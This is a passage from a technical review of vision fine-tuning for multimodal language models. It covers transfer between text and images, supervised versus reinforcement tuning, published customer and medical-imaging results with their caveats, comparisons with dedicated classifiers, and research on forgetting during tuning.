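Images and text pass through the same language layers, so tuning on one can affect the other. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this by inventing 100 people and generating pictures and written descriptions of each. They used LoRA to tune Gemma 3 on either the pictures or the descriptions, then asked it to name the people from new pictures and new descriptions.

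Learning names from either descriptions or pictures helped the model with the other kind of input, but it always did better on the kind it had trained on. Knowledge also transferred better from images to text than from text to images. Larger versions of Gemma 3, with 12 and 27 billion parameters, recognised more people, but the gap was no smaller as a proportion of their scores. Adding captioned pictures of similar people narrowed the gap, but adding captioned pictures of everyday scenes did not.

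In preliminary experiments with a few models, *BLEnD-Vis* (2025) also found that tuning on text questions about everyday life in different cultures consistently improved answers to the same kind of question with pictures.

Reasoning learned from text can also carry over to images. *X-Reasoner* (2025) describes a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that was trained only on text. On three difficult tests with images, it outperformed earlier models of its size that had been trained directly on reasoning about images.

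*Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which also processes audio and video. Text-only training raised the model's average over nine audio-visual reasoning scores from 39.80 to 49.39. Training on audio-visual data raised it only to 47.37 and took more than twice as much computing time. But the text-only training had two stages. The first, supervised tuning, raised the average only to 39.92, and four of the nine scores fell. Almost all of the gain came from the reinforcement learning that followed, so the result gives a customer who plans only supervised tuning on text little reason to expect a similar gain.

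The text-only training also made the model worse at perception. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a short round of reinforcement learning on audio-visual data, which raised perception above its original level and kept 93.5% of the reasoning gain.

They also measured how separate the two skills are. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, they calculated the gradient g_R of the loss on reasoning questions and the gradient g_P of the loss on simple perception questions. Then they removed the part of g_R that points along g_P:

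r = g_R − (g_P · g_R / ‖g_P‖²) g_P

A small step against r leaves the perception loss on the training questions unchanged to a first approximation. On new questions, such a step still reduced the reasoning loss by 82% as much as the original gradient did. The perception loss fell by only 0.06%, compared with 2.08% for a step of the same size along the original gradient. At least near the starting point, training can therefore improve reasoning while barely changing perception.

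Text-only tuning sometimes fails completely on images. *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model* (2025) trained models on tasks in text and tested them on matching tasks with images. After supervised tuning, accuracy on the images was in the worst case more than 94 percentage points below accuracy on the text. Reinforcement learning on text did somewhat better but added only about 5 to 6 points on a task about positions in a grid. Better reasoning helps little if the model can't extract the positions from the picture.

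### Does training on images change what a model does with text?

In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a small model trained to look up information in a text was perfect on inputs like its training data but failed on unfamiliar ones, because it relied on an item's position instead of its content. Further training on an image version of the task nearly doubled its accuracy on unfamiliar text. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so position became a less reliable shortcut.

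*A failure of Imagination* found no such benefit in a different task, counting shapes described only by the coordinates of their lines. Versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral that had learned to process images did no better than the original language models, although they did well when they could see the shapes. They began to do better on the text version after self-distillation, further training in which a model learns from its own outputs. Training on images can therefore help with text, but not reliably.

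Fine-tuning on images can also make a model distrust text. *Words or Vision* (2025) tuned models to answer questions about an image when the accompanying text might be misleading. Accuracy with misleading text rose from 28.69% to 71.25%. The 1,000 training examples included some with no images, and when LLaVA-NeXT-7B was trained without these, it tended to reject text even when the text was helpful. A customer who tunes a model to trust its images should therefore include examples in which the text is right.

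### Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The method suits visual tasks with answers that software can check, such as a category, a count or a bounding box.

Chu and colleagues compared it with supervised tuning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, using two tasks. In the first, the model saw a picture of four cards and had to combine their values into a sum that equals 24. In the second, it followed directions through real streets by recognising landmarks. After training, the researchers changed either the rules or what the model saw. The table gives the results on the changed tasks, in per cent:

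| Training condition | Test condition | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king all count as 10 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Black suits | Red suits | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Compass directions | Left and right (share of correct steps) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Routes in New York | Routes in cities worldwide | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

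Supervised tuning made the model worse in every case, while reinforcement learning made it better and also improved its reading of the cards.

The comparison was less even than the table suggests. The "before" model had already received some supervised tuning, and in a text version of the card game, reinforcement learning failed without it because the untuned model didn't follow the required format. During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise its answer after feedback from a checking program. In the text version, ten rounds of checking improved performance under the changed rules by 5.99 points, compared with 0.48 for a single round. Supervised tuning also did worse on the card images even under the original rules, so its poor results with red suits may reflect a training run that never worked properly.

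Lin and colleagues repeated the text-only version of the card game with smaller language models and traced the failure to the unchanging rule in the training prompts. When face cards counted as 5, a supervised Llama model scored 0%. Varying the rule during training raised this to 64%, and adding worked reasoning to the answers raised it to 93%, compared with 87% for reinforcement learning.

Lu and colleagues tested a different explanation on images. They used a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, in which the model answers each question several times. The weight of each answer in training depends on its advantage:

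A = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

In GRPO, if two of eight answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes almost nothing to training. Questions the model can't answer therefore have little effect in GRPO, while supervised tuning trains on them like any others.

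Lu and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on photographs of 100 kinds of object. Training only on pictures the model had got wrong in all eight attempts raised its accuracy on similar photographs by 7 points but lowered its accuracy on artistic renditions by 14 points. Training on pictures it sometimes got right raised accuracy on photographs by the same amount and slightly improved it on artistic renditions. The hardest pictures also produced the largest gradients, so a few of them could have a large effect on the weights.

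They then compared the methods on the full set of photographs and on a second task, drawing boxes around objects. Averaged over four unfamiliar tests, supervised tuning scored 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, and supervised tuning with the hardest examples filtered out 61.1%. (The paper gives the last figure as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.) GRPO took three to five times as long as the filtered supervised tuning. But on photographs like those in the training set, ordinary supervised tuning was best, with 93.7% compared with 91.4% after filtering and 90.8% for GRPO. A factory whose camera always takes the same kind of picture may therefore prefer ordinary supervised tuning.

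Filtering also has a drawback for a customer who wants to teach the model something new. If the base model has never learned the name Danbo, it will give eight wrong answers for every picture of one, and the filter will remove the examples that prompted the customer to tune the model. Even if those examples were kept, training on them with GRPO would teach the model almost nothing. Lu's experiment used common object categories, and the model had already been trained on 400 examples of the task before the sorting, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect unfamiliar categories.

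The base model also matters. *VisGym* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B the same supervised tuning on visual puzzles and found that Qwen3-VL-8B did better on harder versions absent from their training. Supervised tuning may therefore be less weak on current models than Chu's results for a 2024 Llama model suggest. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) criticizes such comparisons more broadly, because many differ at once in their training settings, data and base models, and some measure the loss of old abilities instead of the learning of new ones.

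Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied the effect of the amount of training data, using text-only Qwen models and mathematics problems. In a typical comparison, reinforcement learning trains on eight answers per problem and supervised tuning on one. When supervised tuning used as many answers as reinforcement learning, about 138,000, it did about as well on general reasoning, and with a suitable mixture of answers it did better. But 90% of the answers in the best mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so a customer copying this method would have to run reinforcement learning first or obtain such a model from someone else.

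## How much does vision fine-tuning improve a model?

Published gains from vision fine-tuning range from nothing to more than 60 percentage points. The largest gains are on tasks the base model did badly, and gains can disappear on images from a different source than the training images. Much of the evidence on hosted tuning comes from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it shows gains over a model that is now old.

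### The customer results of 2024

When OpenAI launched its service, it presented results from three customers. Grab, a delivery and ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia, makes maps from street photographs that its drivers collect. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 examples to count lane dividers and locate traffic signs. OpenAI reports that accuracy improved by 20% for lane counts and by 13% for the position of speed-limit signs. Automat, which builds software agents that operate other programs, trained GPT-4o on screenshots to find a button or field from its description. Its agent's success rate rose from 16.60% to 61.67%. Automat also trained the model on 200 images of insurance documents and gained 7% in F1, a measure of how well it extracted information. For Coframe's web pages, OpenAI reports a 26% improvement in consistent style and correct layout.

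OpenAI describes Automat's improvement as 272%. This is a relative gain, the increase divided by the starting value: (61.67 − 16.60) / 16.60 = 2.72. The increase is 45 percentage points, and the relative gain looks large because the starting value was low. From a start of 50%, the same increase would be a relative gain of 90%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its figures for Grab and Coframe are relative gains or percentage points. If the base model counted lanes correctly in 60% of Grab's photographs, a relative gain of 20% would bring it to 72%, while a gain of 20 points would bring it to 80%.

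F1 combines precision, the share of extracted items that are right, with recall, the share of all the items in the documents that the model extracts correctly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a set of documents contains 100 items, and a model extracts 80, of which 60 are right. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A 7% gain in F1 would raise it to 0.71 if the gain is relative, or to 0.74 if it is in percentage points.

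The announcement gives no test-set sizes, no starting scores except Automat's, and no account of how anyone judged the style of a web page. It doesn't mention any independent check. On a test of 50 photographs, a 13-point gain would be six or seven pictures, which could easily be chance. Automat's 45-point gain would be unlikely to be chance unless the test was very small. OpenAI compared the tuned models only with the base GPT-4o, so a better prompt or a conventional object detector might have done as well.

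### Book covers and dog breeds

In OpenAI's book-cover tutorial, a model tuned on 150 covers answered 485 questions about 100 other covers. Tuning raised its accuracy on yes/no questions from 87.89% to 90.53%. Those percentages correspond to 190 questions, so the gain was five more right answers. On open questions, such as the title or genre, accuracy rose from 46.1% to 64.07%, or 53 more right answers out of 295.

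The scoring favoured the untuned model. Its answers counted as right if they contained the correct text anywhere, while the tuned model's answers had to match it exactly. The lenient rule could also credit wrong answers, since a search for "no" finds a match in "know". If both models had been scored by the lenient rule, the gap on open questions would have been 22 points instead of 18.

But much of the gain seems to come from matching the dataset's wording. The largest improvement was on genre, where the tuned model had learned the dataset's category names. When OpenAI had GPT-4o grade the open answers by similarity, the tuned model gave many more near-exact answers than the untuned model but about as many incorrect ones. Exact wording is useful to a customer whose software accepts only certain category names, but it is not evidence that the model's vision improved.

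Microsoft's *A Developer’s Guide to Fine-Tuning GPT-4o for Image Classification* (2025) describes an experiment with photographs of 120 dog breeds. The experiment used 40 photographs of each breed for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. Microsoft also trained a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a conventional kind of image classifier, on the same data.

| | Base GPT-4o | Tuned GPT-4o | Small CNN |
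|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.67% | 82.67% | 61.67% |
| Right answers out of 600 | 442 | 496 | 370 |
| Average time per photograph | 1.67 seconds | 1.51 seconds | Not measured |
| Cost | Use only | $152 for training, an hourly hosting fee, and 10% more for use | Under 30 minutes of training; cheap to run |

The 9-point gain is probably real, because the sampling error on 600 photographs is about 3 points either way. Five photographs per breed are too few to tell which breeds improved. All the photographs came from one public collection, so the experiment doesn't test how the model would do on a customer's pictures.

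The comparison with the CNN is weak evidence about conventional classifiers in general. Microsoft, which sells the tuning service, acknowledges that the network was not meant to be state of the art and had only limited training. A network pretrained on millions of photographs would have been a fairer comparison. Microsoft estimates that a CNN typically classifies an image in tens of milliseconds, so even a weak one is much faster than a multimodal model.

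### Medical images

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing a Multimodal Large Language Model for Ultrasound-Based Thyroid Nodule Malignancy Classification*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to tell malignant thyroid lumps from benign ones. They trained it on 40 ultrasound images from published articles and used 10 more for validation. They then compared four approaches: a detailed prompt based on medical guidelines, the same prompt with ten labelled examples, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning combined with the ten examples.

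The measure in the table is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen malignant nodule as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| GPT-4o with | Public database, 80 clear images | Public test set, 1,000 images | Hospital patients, 84 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.704 | 0.573 | 0.668 |
| Ten examples | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.629 |
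| Tuning | 0.791 | 0.615 | 0.717 |
| Tuning and ten examples | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.836 |

Tuning alone did better than the prompt on all three sets, but the difference was not statistically significant on the two public ones. Tuning combined with examples was significantly better than the prompt on all three, though its score varied a great deal between sources. Two doctors had picked the 80 images for clarity, while the 1,000 images were uncurated and 73% of them showed malignant nodules.

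The hospital patients were difficult to diagnose. Repeated needle biopsies had been inconclusive, and surgery later established the diagnosis. The tuned model with examples correctly identified 95.1% of the benign nodules, compared with 70.7% for the consensus of three specialists. It detected about as many cancers as they did, but it missed 12 of 43, so a doctor couldn't use it to rule out cancer.

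Li and colleagues also tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on the same 40 images, so customers have been able to tune at least one Gemini model on images. Neither tuning nor examples improved its AUC on any of the three sets. On the two sets with more cancers, it called almost every nodule malignant, whichever approach the researchers used. A training file that helps one model may therefore not help another.

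In open models, the gain from fine-tuning depends heavily on how well the model did beforehand. Google's MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with additional training on medical text and images. According to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), tuning the 4-billion-parameter version on microscope images of colon tissue raised its F1 from about a third to about 94%. Accuracy at detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays rose only from about 86% to 88%, though F1 rose by about 12 points. Accuracy can understate such an improvement when most X-rays are negative, because a model that misses many collapsed lungs still gets most X-rays right.

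In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues (2026) tuned MedGemma and the ordinary Gemma 3 on these two tasks and on pictures of skin lesions. They used either all the training data or a tenth of it. Scores generally rose, and MedGemma's lead was particularly clear with a tenth of the data. On the X-rays, the tuned Gemma 3 gave the most common answer for every picture, which makes it useless for diagnosis. The study was peer-reviewed and published in *Nature Medicine*, but it is not independent, because the researchers work for or with Google.

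A model can also improve a lot and still be far from usable. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), tuning MedGemma on photographs of skin conditions raised its accuracy from 16.73% to 47.32%, but the tuned model was still wrong more than half the time. The tuning also lowered its accuracy on other medical questions by about 5 points.

### Could examples in the prompt do as well?

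Li's results suggest that adding examples to GPT-4o's prompt was no substitute for fine-tuning it. Ten examples lowered the AUC on two sets and raised it on the third, but none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the detailed prompt had already constrained the model's reasoning and that ten images offered too little variety. Fine-tuning also used more images, 40 instead of ten.

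The book-cover tutorial also found a gain from tuning when both the tuned and the untuned model had six worked examples in the prompt. But the examples put reasoning before the answer, even though the instructions asked for the final answer only, and the untuned model imitated the examples. A corrected prompt might have achieved some of the gain without tuning.

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) found that earlier training on documents that mix images and text improves a model's ability to use examples, while training to follow instructions can weaken it.

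Newer models may need less tuning. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) gave a vision-language model five example pictures per category and asked it to classify new pictures. On four sets of closely related categories, it classified 80% to 100% correctly. Small classifiers trained for the task correctly classified 24% to 73% of the objects they found. The vision-language model had an advantage because its pictures were already cropped to the object, while the small classifiers had to find the object first.

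On these four sets, the large model did almost as well with only the category names, so it probably knew the categories already. When the researchers replaced the names with arbitrary group labels, accuracy with the five examples stayed about the same or rose, so the model could also match pictures by appearance. On microscope images of cell lines, which were less familiar to it, the model scored close to chance with the names alone, and the examples helped.

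Prompting the large model is expensive and slow for large volumes. Each query cost between $0.0055 and $0.0267, so a million pictures would cost between $5,500 and $26,700. Each query also took 1.0 to 3.3 seconds, while one of the small classifiers took 6.4 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor. The study did not tune the large model, so it compares prompting with small classifiers, not with vision fine-tuning.

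### Could a dedicated vision model do better?

In *Estimating LVEF from ECG with GPT-4o Fine-Tuned Vision*, Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues (2025) compared a fine-tuned GPT-4o with a CNN that their hospital had developed. Both models had to detect whether a patient's heart was pumping weakly from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. GPT-4o was tuned on 20 images, while the CNN's developers had about 30,000 recordings. The test covered 202 other patients from the same hospital, 24 of whom had the condition.

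| | Accuracy | Weak hearts detected | Positive results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned GPT-4o | 79.9% | 72.9% | 34.0% |
| Four clinicians, average | 74.9% | 65.6% | 27.9% |
| CNN | 89.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% |

Accuracy is a poor measure because a program that declared every heart healthy would score 88.1%. The CNN also did better in the other two columns. The tuned model did better than the average clinician after seeing only 20 examples, which could matter to a clinic without a large archive. But the study was designed to compare the model with clinicians and the CNN, so it doesn't isolate how much tuning added. Increasing the training set to 30 images didn't clearly help, because the model detected more weak hearts but also raised more false alarms.

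A language model can explain its answer, which is an advantage over a CNN, but the explanations in this study were mostly wrong. GPT-4o usually justified a positive result by citing a particular fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Its explanation was fully correct for only two of 16 patients it correctly identified as having a weak heart.

Dedicated models also keep an advantage in other fields. On the colon tissue images, the tuned MedGemma still performed slightly worse than a system built on Virchow, a vision model for microscope images of tissue. Sellergren and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models may still do better on some tasks, but argue that a single flexible model saves developers from building a separate system for every disease and image type.

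In factories, the choice of model depends partly on what the inspector needs. *GenAU* (2026) describes a vision-language model that can detect a defect, mark its pixels, name its type and describe it in words. Adding language made the model somewhat worse at detecting and marking defects. If the factory only needs to know whether a part is faulty, a small classifier may be enough. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (2026) cites one with 5.4 million parameters that identified defects in wind turbines and solar panels with 98.9% accuracy. The paper reports that figure second-hand, without comparing the classifier with a tuned language model on the same pictures.

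A customer with an open model can instead keep its vision encoder and train a small classifier on the feature vectors it produces. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) found that a linear classifier, which only computes a weighted sum of the features for each category, recognised similar-looking categories much better than the models' own answers did. The features contained the information, but the language model didn't reliably connect it to the right name. Vision fine-tuning may improve that connection, but a customer who only needs a category can use the linear classifier without the language model.

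Some published comparisons leave out important baselines. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) reports that a tuned MedGemma reached a mean accuracy of 80.37% and outperformed GPT-4o by 10.7 to 11.8 points on four diseases. However, the researchers did not tune GPT-4o or train a CNN for comparison. The result supports tuning for these tasks, but it doesn't show that MedGemma was the better model to tune or that a language model was needed.

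### Could a newer base model do as well?

Changing models can sometimes raise accuracy by several points. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* tested two untuned OpenAI models on 917 medical cases with images. GPT-4o answered 88.3% correctly, and the newer o1 answered 93.9%. Both models are now old. The cases were general medical questions with text as well as images, so the gain may have come from better reasoning rather than better vision.

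In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and compared it with nine much more recent untuned models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The questions were of the form "Is there a polyp?" A model can often answer these correctly without looking closely at the image, because people usually ask about a polyp when there is one.

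To detect this, Gurram used software to erase the polyp or other lesion and fill the gap with plausible tissue. As a control, he made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the picture and left the lesion intact. His main measure is the difference between two rates:

gap = P(no lesion reported | lesion erased) − P(no lesion reported | control edit)

A model that always gives the same answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a gap of zero. The nine large models found most real lesions, but they also reported a lesion in 41% to 62% of the pictures from which the software had erased it, and their gaps were between 0.27 and 0.47. The tuned model reported a lesion in 9.6% of those pictures and had a gap of 0.76. On this test, therefore, newer and much larger models did not make tuning unnecessary.

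But the test favoured the tuned model, because its training had included pictures with erased lesions. The erasures were also imperfect. Two trainee doctors, who didn't know which pictures Gurram had edited, still saw a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased pictures, so some of the large models' answers may have been reasonable. The doctors' readings best supported the erasures in the colonoscopy pictures, where the large models reported 45% of the erased polyps and the tuned model reported 1%. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher.

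Gurram also found that a linear classifier on the untuned Qwen model's internal vectors could already separate images with erased lesions from those with intact ones, with an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.85 to 0.90 after tuning. Tuning seems to have taught the model mainly to use information it already had. He then tried twelve further changes to the training or the system, including reinforcement learning and LoRA on the vision encoder. Those that appeared to help only made the model more likely to answer "no" or refer the case to a doctor, without making it better at telling the images apart.

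On chest X-rays from a new group of patients, the tuned model detected none of 48 collapsed lungs. Gurram traced the failure to the first stage of training, which had included only four images of the condition, and to a later stage that made the model less likely to report conditions. After he added patients with collapsed lungs to every stage, the model detected 53 of 100 cases in new patients. Its results on the main test did not change, so that test had not revealed the failure. A customer would need to test each condition separately on images from outside the training source.

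## What does a model forget when it is tuned on a visual task?

Tuning a model on one visual task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. For example, tuning MedGemma to classify skin conditions lowered its score on other medical questions by about 5 points. In other experiments, the loss ranges from nothing to most of a model's general ability, depending on the task, the length of the training and which weights it changes. Some of the loss is only a tendency to answer in the wrong format, and later training on a different task can partly reverse it.

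### Early gains and later losses

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested multimodal models as image classifiers. In one experiment they tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as airplane and ship. They then tested it on CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet, which have 100 categories each. One kind of training changed only the projector, and the other also added LoRA weights to the language model. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

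| Training on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| Projector, one pass | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 |
| Projector, three passes | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| Projector and LoRA, one pass | 89.9 | 0.4 | 15.6 |
| Projector and LoRA, three passes | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |

One pass of projector training improved accuracy on all three sets. Zhai and colleagues think it brought the image vectors closer to the language model's representation of words, which would help with any photograph. After two more passes, accuracy had risen little further on CIFAR-10 and had lost part of its gain on the other two sets. When they tuned the projector on CIFAR-100 instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 64.5% after one pass, then fell to 52.3% after two and 31.5% after three. Even the early benefit was limited to similar pictures, since one pass through CIFAR-10 lowered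 accuracy on handwritten digits from 57.0% to 20.5%.

With LoRA, accuracy on CIFAR-100 collapsed after a single pass through the fine-tuning data. The wrong answers suggest that the model still recognised roughly what was in the picture but chose from the labels in its fine-tuning data. A model tuned on handwritten digits described a photograph of an airplane as "The airplane is 8." After tuning on CIFAR-10, the model labelled 95% of French bulldogs "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship".

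The scoring method therefore has a large effect on the results. GPT-3.5 graded the answers in the main experiment and would reject "The airplane is 8." Zhai and colleagues also tried a program that accepts this answer because it matches each answer to the most similar label. The digit-tuned LoRA model got 7% of CIFAR-10 right under the stricter grading and 62% under the looser grading, compared with 68% before tuning. But a LoRA model tuned on CIFAR-100 scored 41% on CIFAR-10 even under the looser grading, so the form of the answer doesn't account for all of the loss.

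### Which part of the model to train

Zhu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They tuned models on their five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and reading clocks. The models went through each training set once, for a total of 107,910 examples. After each skill, the researchers tested the models on eight held-out benchmarks covering charts, documents, diagrams, science questions and everyday scenes.

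They also trained different parts of the model separately. Each layer of the language model has a self-attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the vector at each position independently. The attention part has four matrices, called the attention projections, and the MLP has three, called gate, up and down.

The table shows results for LLaVA-OneVision 7B in percentage points, averaged over three orderings of the five skills. "Learning" is the gain on each skill right after training on it. The other columns compare scores at the end of the sequence with earlier ones.

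| Part trained | Learning | Change on skills learned earlier | Change on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | +29.9 | −25.9 | −27.4 |
| All language layers | +31.8 | −23.5 | −23.3 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −12.7 | −10.8 |
| Projector | +2.3 | −0.8 | −1.3 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | −2.3 | −0.6 |
| All MLP matrices | +31.1 | −19.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP gate and up | +30.5 | −4.2 | −2.1 |

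Training only the gate and up matrices kept almost all of the learning and avoided most of the forgetting. Tuning the vision encoder did poorly on both learning and forgetting. When it was tuned on birds, the model's counting accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.1%, even though the language layers stayed frozen. The number of trained weights doesn't explain the difference, because the gate and up matrices have 3.8 billion weights and the encoder has only 0.4 billion.

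Someone tuning a model on a single task should expect a smaller loss than 23.3 points. When Zhu and colleagues trained all language layers on one skill at a time, starting from the original model each time, the held-out average fell by a mean of 2.8 points across the five skills. Training on birds caused no loss, while the drop was 0.7 points each for medical questions and text reading, 4.6 for clocks and 7.7 for counting. The amount a model learned poorly predicted the amount it forgot, since training on birds produced the second-largest gain of the five.

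The order in which the skills are trained also matters. Training all language layers in the researchers' default order, which ends with clocks, lowered the held-out score by 9.5 points. The average drop over three orders was 23.3 points, so the drops for the other two must have averaged about 30 points. A customer who keeps adding skills to the same model could therefore get very different results from the same training files, depending on their order.

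Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment in the default order on two other open models. Each cell gives learning, then the change on the held-out benchmarks:

| Part trained | LLaVA-NeXT 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All language layers | +36.2 / −35.9 | +16.8 / −24.6 |
| Vision encoder and projector | +0.1 / −13.4 | +12.1 / −6.2 |
| Attention projections | +28.3 / −7.7 | +16.1 / +0.6 |
| MLP gate and up | +28.0 / −8.7 | +16.8 / −4.6 |

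Training only the attention projections again caused the least forgetting, but LLaVA-NeXT still lost 7.7 points. Qwen2.5-VL learned less, partly because it started from higher scores. Training all its language layers lowered its counting accuracy from 58.6% to 47.0%. The learning rate was four times the one for LLaVA-OneVision, which may have contributed. All three models are older than Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, and the study didn't include commercial models.

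### Why learning to count can spoil descriptions

Zhu and colleagues explain most of the forgetting as a shift in the words the model tends to produce. Their argument depends on how a language model builds up its answer. At each position the model keeps a running vector, and each layer adds the output of its attention part, a, and of its MLP, f:

final vector = initial vector + Σ (a + f)

The sum runs over all the layers. The model then multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, so anything a layer adds can directly raise or lower the scores. Because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, adding 3 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 20.

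Attention mostly routes information. Three of its matrices determine which positions to draw on and what to take from them, and the fourth writes the result into the running vector. The MLP, for an input vector x, computes

f = W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

The gate and up matrices detect features of the input. For example, one feature might respond to several similar objects in a picture. The function φ and the element-by-element multiplication ⊙ determine how active each feature is. The down matrix then converts each active feature into a vector and adds it to the running total.

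Every answer in the counting file gives a number. Training can lower the loss either by improving the model's counting or by changing the down matrix so that common features raise the scores of number words. The second change also affects other requests, because the same features are active when a user asks for a description of a picture, and they push the model towards a number. After Zhu and colleagues trained all MLP matrices on counting, the model captioned a picture of two boots "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange." If the down matrix stays frozen, training can change when a feature is active but not which words it makes more likely.

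To measure the shift, they had the model caption 100 pictures unrelated to counting. At each position in a caption, they recorded the highest probability the model gave to any of 38 number tokens, such as "2" or "three", and then averaged over positions and pictures. For a caption of four tokens with highest probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 and 0.01, the average would be 0.16. This average rose sharply when they trained all language layers or all MLP matrices, and stayed near its original level when they trained only the attention projections. Across training steps and methods, its rank correlation with the held-out score was −0.84, so models that gave number tokens higher probabilities tended to do worse on the benchmarks.

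The correlation alone is weak evidence, because many things change together during a training run. Two further experiments are more convincing. Zhu and colleagues formed their hypothesis after noticing that attention training caused little forgetting, but they predicted the benefit of freezing the down matrix before testing it. They also found that most of the shift in scores arose in the last few layers. When they froze the last 5 of the model's 28 layers, it learned about as much as when they trained all 28, and it forgot much less.

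### Partial recovery

Some abilities came back when the model learned something unrelated. This suggests they had not been lost, because the model should need practice to regain a lost ability. With all language layers trained, LLaVA-OneVision's held-out average fell from 76.3% after training on birds to 66.4% after counting, then rose to 74.3% after medical questions, which have more varied answers. Its tendency to produce numbers also fell after the medical training, and it went back to writing ordinary captions.

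The effect was more extreme in Qwen2.5-VL. These are its scores in per cent as it learned the five skills, again with all language layers trained:

| After training on | Birds | Held-out average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Birds | 93.8 | 59.5 |
| Counting | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| Medical questions | 64.4 | 45.1 |
| Text in photographs | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Clocks | 91.5 | 53.2 |

The bird test has 32 options, so random guessing would score about 3%. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer answered with a letter. By the end, it had regained almost all of its accuracy without seeing another bird in training.

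The recovery was incomplete on the held-out benchmarks, and clock training lowered both models' averages again. Zhu and colleagues suspect that each new task introduces its own smaller bias, which a measure based on number words would not detect. Their explanation also fits less well when training changes only the vision encoder. Every matrix in the language model then stays the same, so the damage must start with the image vectors.

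### Loss of language ability

Zhu's held-out benchmarks test vision and language together, so they are weak evidence of how a model performs on tasks without images. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) used seven text-only tests to compare two language models with the versions that developers had put through visual instruction tuning.

Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.6% to 55.2% on school mathematics problems and from 52.0% to 42.8% on difficult science questions. Its average over the seven tests fell from 62.9% to 57.1%, though it did slightly better on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Mistral 7B's average fell by only 1.5 points. Its mathematics score dropped from 40.0% to 34.0%, but its score on commonsense questions rose from 66.4% to 73.6%.

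A customer's run is usually much shorter than this kind of training, so the model may lose less of its language ability. But the customer's training file often lacks the text that developers mix in to protect that ability. A customer who also uses the tuned model to summarise reports or do calculations should test those tasks separately.

### Comparing the remedies

Zhu and colleagues compared several ways to reduce forgetting on LLaVA-OneVision. The table gives final scores in per cent for the default order, so they aren't comparable with the averages over three orders. Distillation, LoRA and weight averaging all used the MLP matrices.

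| Method | Average on the five skills | Held-out average | Training examples per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 43.9 | 76.4 | |
| All language layers | 68.8 | 66.9 | Not reported |
| All MLP matrices | 72.0 | 72.8 | 1.44 |
| Attention projections only | 66.6 | 76.5 | 1.46 |
| MLP gate and up only | 73.4 | 76.2 | 1.45 |
| Distillation from the old model | 71.0 | 75.9 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 | 1.27 |
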